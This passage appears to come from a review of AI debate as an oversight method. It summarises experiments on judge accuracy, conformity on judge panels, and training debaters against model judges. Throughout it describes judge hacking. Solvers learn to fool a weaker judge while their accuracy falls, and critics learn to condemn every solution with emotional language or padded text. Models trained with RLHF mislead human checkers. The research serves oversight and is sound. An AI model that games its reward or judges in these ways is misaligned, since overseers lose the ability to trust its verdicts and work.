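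Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, answered a fair number of questions correctly before the debate, but its accuracy fell close to chance afterward. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, because such a judge can still learn something and is able to follow the arguments. People don't fit this explanation easily, since they presumably knew the least and still benefited. The models also had less room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly before the debate.

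The researchers created model judges with false beliefs by instructing them to hold those beliefs. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when its assigned belief was false, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% under the same conditions. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may therefore have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognize a good argument.

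Putting copies of a model on a panel added pressure to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%), even though they had been slightly more confident. Panels of seven copies had shown the same imbalance.

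Requiring the three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, mainly because accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% among panels in which most judges started with the true belief. A minority with a false belief could evidently persuade a correct majority.

Discussion helped only diverse panels. Panels of seven judges with different underlying models and personas improved from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after discussing it. Diverse panels of three also reversed the imbalance between right and wrong minorities, but the difference from uniform panels was clear only with seven judges and could have been chance with three (p = 0.21).

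### How debate can help while style still moves verdicts

The experiments on prior beliefs and the detective stories measured different things. Rahman and Carro compared judges before and after debates in which neither side was given a special style. Liu compared debates in which one side or the other was given one. Debate can raise average accuracy even if rewriting a speech still wins its side extra verdicts, just as a court can usually reach the right decision even though a better lawyer improves either side's chances.

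How much rhetorical style matters depends partly on how strong the evidence is. In the detective stories, using it multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. If it had the same effect elsewhere and only the wrong side used it, the correct side's odds would be divided by about 1.44.

| Debates | Judge accuracy measured | If only the wrong side used the style |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific developments, no hidden source | 57.6% | 48.5% |
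| COVID-19 claims, cited sources | 70.1% | 61.9% |
| Science fiction stories, verified quotations | 88% | 83.6% |

The same style would erase debate's advantage over a coin flip in the first case but reduce it by only about four points in the last. This favors the view that the outcome depends on what the judge can check, because checkable evidence gives the correct side a lead that is harder to overcome with style.

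The calculation may overstate or understate the effect of style. Judges who can verify a quotation might ignore style altogether, and an opponent who is free to respond might point it out. But a debater could also combine several styles or adapt them to a judge's known beliefs, and Liu and colleagues tried neither. A direct test would record judges' beliefs before each debate, give one side a persuasive style, and let the opponent respond to it in half of the debates.

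## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Training debaters to win is the hardest test of a judge, because a model rewarded for winning learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses, including some too rare to appear in an ordinary test of judge accuracy. Selecting the most persuasive of several drafts has a similar effect, but is limited to what the model already writes.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how this begins by training a small model on mathematics problems, with a model judge as the only source of reward and no opponent. Training reinforces a flawed kind of answer only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates for each flaw. For example, if 2% of the 256 answers in a training step have some flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, the model receives about three undeserved rewards per step. In all 12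 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the flaw with the highest product. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, so testing the judge alone would often have identified the wrong flaw.

The flaws appeared naturally only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the model before training. Three runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation. The experiment therefore predicts which weakness a model will exploit first, but not how soon an ordinary model would find one. Exploitation also occurred only on problems the model rarely solved, which is a concern for debate because it is meant for hard problems. Training compared several attempts at the same problem, so a wrongly accepted answer stood out more when few other attempts were rewarded.

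### Early results with and without an opponent

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and another to write programs. People had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to test a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after the models were trained, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect work that they approved rose by 24.1 points for the story questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

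Errors in the setup may explain much of this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post for ICLR Blogposts, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll report that the original code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model, which scored answers during training, was never given the stories. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three training setups and none of the tests with people. Still, if a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right.

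Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) added an opponent in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. A small model, Llama 3 8B, debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. Training favored speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant in the same way did not improve it.

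After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, while the consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself. The debater's skill also carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultant's did, which suggests that the consultant had learned the quirks of one judge.

Rebuttal seems to have added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read a separate case for each answer, written by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. As in other hidden-evidence debates, the judge probably benefited mainly from seeing quotations for both sides.

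### A solver and a critic with a weaker judge

In their mathematics experiment of August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own and was not updated during training.

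Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a single solver that gave its solutions directly to the judge. They also trained a solver with rewards based on the answer key, to estimate the best result that training could achieve.

The lone solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to influence the judge instead of solving the problem, and one such behavior appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training a lone solver.

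Skill at fooling the judge may also transfer to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when the reward came from the model judge than when it came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### How a correlation reveals judge hacking

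Kenton and colleagues tracked judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well verdicts agree with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions that it rejects. FP is the number of incorrect solutions that it accepts, and TN is the number of incorrect solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

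The table shows an invented example in which 70 of 100 solutions are correct throughout.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted (of 70) | Incorrect solutions accepted (of 30) | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| After the solver learns to fool it | 68 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| After a critic learns to fool it | 20 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The solver's reward rises in one case and falls in the other, even though the quality of its work doesn't change. The MCC falls by about the same amount in both cases, so it can be used to detect hacking by either side.

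The lone solver's MCC and accuracy both fell while its reward rose. A falling MCC alone wouldn't prove hacking, because a solver's remaining mistakes may be subtler and harder to judge as it improves, but improvement can't explain the drop in accuracy. With debate, the MCC remained stable for much longer.

### What 45% of the gap means

At its peak, the lone solver answered 72.63% of new problems correctly. The solver trained with debate reached 74.74%, and the one trained with the answer key reached 77.30%. Debate therefore recovered

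(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

The percentage makes a gain of about two points sound large. It also depends heavily on the result with the answer key, which comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 57% of the gap if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher.

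Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak accuracy was really higher than the lone solver's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also needed the answer key to locate each peak. In practice, debate's larger advantage would be that its accuracy doesn't collapse after the peak.

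### Why critics needed word limits

These results depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer text. Kenton and colleagues write in a post about the experiment that accuracy then collapsed. They say the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. They expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless developers restrain the debaters.

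A limit that prevents padding may also prevent a valid objection, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The limits also did not make the critics honest. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did, even when they were instructed to confirm correct solutions. They pointed out real gaps, but they also quibbled over wording and used emphatic language.

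Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic. Developers would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate, so the critic can argue its case regardless of the merits, as a lawyer might. This defense is reasonable if the proposer still learns to give correct answers, but it gives up the hope that both debaters would do best by telling the truth.

Another test suggests that telling the judge the truth may not be enough to convince it. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was resistant to changing its verdict, in which case knowing the right answer would help the critic little.

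### Better solutions but worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that solutions can improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder competition maths problems in the MATH dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but less than when rewards were based on the answer key.

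In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke twice, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

The proposer kept improving although even its correct solutions usually lost. Training compared each solution's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem, so the proposer could learn from small differences. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance rate to 10% for correct solutions and 2% for incorrect ones. A correct solution still receives five times as much reward on average. Training would stop favoring correct solutions only if the attacks worked equally well against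 both.

Such verdicts can be good enough for training and still be no use for checking finished work. A company that required each research paper to survive several debates before using it would reject most of its sound papers.

Wells and colleagues ran each version only once and spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the lone solver. They describe the gain in accuracy as early evidence that training debaters could work, and think the judge hacking may be the more important finding.

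### More convincing without an opponent

Without a critic, a judge tends to make the opposite mistake and accept too much. In July 2026, Zhou trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. A judge who accepts every answer overstates accuracy by the share of answers that are wrong, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed that share. With 21% of answers correct at the start, the largest possible gap was 79 points, and the actual gap reached 73.5. When the model could write out its reasoning and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was less than nine points. The 94% figure therefore shows how badly this kind of training can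 go on problems the model usually gets wrong.

Adding judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all of them agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer first worked far better, reducing its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this protects the judge only as far as it can solve the problem itself, and debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve.

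*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested 12 combinations of small models and frozen judges, again without an opponent. Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang measured this, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. Rewards from the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards seem to have limited its improvement. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either kind of reward.

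Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up being fooled less badly. Wang could not establish whether hacking also happens sooner when the judge is weak compared with the model it judges.

In one case, a judge accepted a wrong answer that a critic could have refuted in one short sentence. The model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge could have checked the critic's correction by adding the three numbers.

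### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments by Kenton and colleagues (short critiques), Wells and colleagues (longer critiques) and Zhou (no critic).

| | Short critiques | Longer critiques | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition mathematics | Competition mathematics | Grade-school mathematics |
| Starting ability | Slightly below the judge, with room to improve | High, but held back by a limit on reasoning | About 21% correct, with reasoning suppressed |
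| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words | Not applicable |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose | Stayed flat |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for longer than without a critic | Rejected more correct solutions | Accepted more wrong solutions |

Wells and colleagues blame the spurious critiques on their protocol, in which the critic always gains from a rejection and has the last word. The main debates by Kenton and colleagues had both features, so these can't explain the difference on their own. The length of the critiques is a more likely cause, especially since critics also came to dominate when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit.

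The judge's ability probably matters too. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning and kept its response under 50 words, the critic began to bluff and the verdicts became less reliable. Adding a rebuttal made the judge focus more on the mathematics, although the proposer then used emphatic language too.

Kenton and colleagues emphasize that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the model learning to work within that limit. This would help explain how accuracy could rise while the judge was becoming less reliable, but nobody has tested it. Running the same debates with 100-word critiques would show how much of the hacking came from the critiques' length.

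### Whether the critic needs training

Developers could leave critics untrained to avoid teaching them to hack the judge. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. When there was no critic, this selection made solutions to programming problems less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the loss of accuracy, and also selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference.

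Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train both sides together, because frozen critics did no better than no critic in their early runs. The two results may be compatible. Unlike selecting among drafts, training can teach a proposer a trick that works on every problem, and a frozen critic can't adapt to that trick. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 questions in their main experiments, too few to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

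Changing the rules is another option. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing critics when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. But rules based on theory may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe misaligned incentives in prover-estimator debates even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

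All these methods may also look better on mathematics than they would on other tasks. A judge can check a disputed sum but may have no comparable way to check whether a research plan is promising. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on such tasks, where a critic might mislead the judge in fewer than 150 words.
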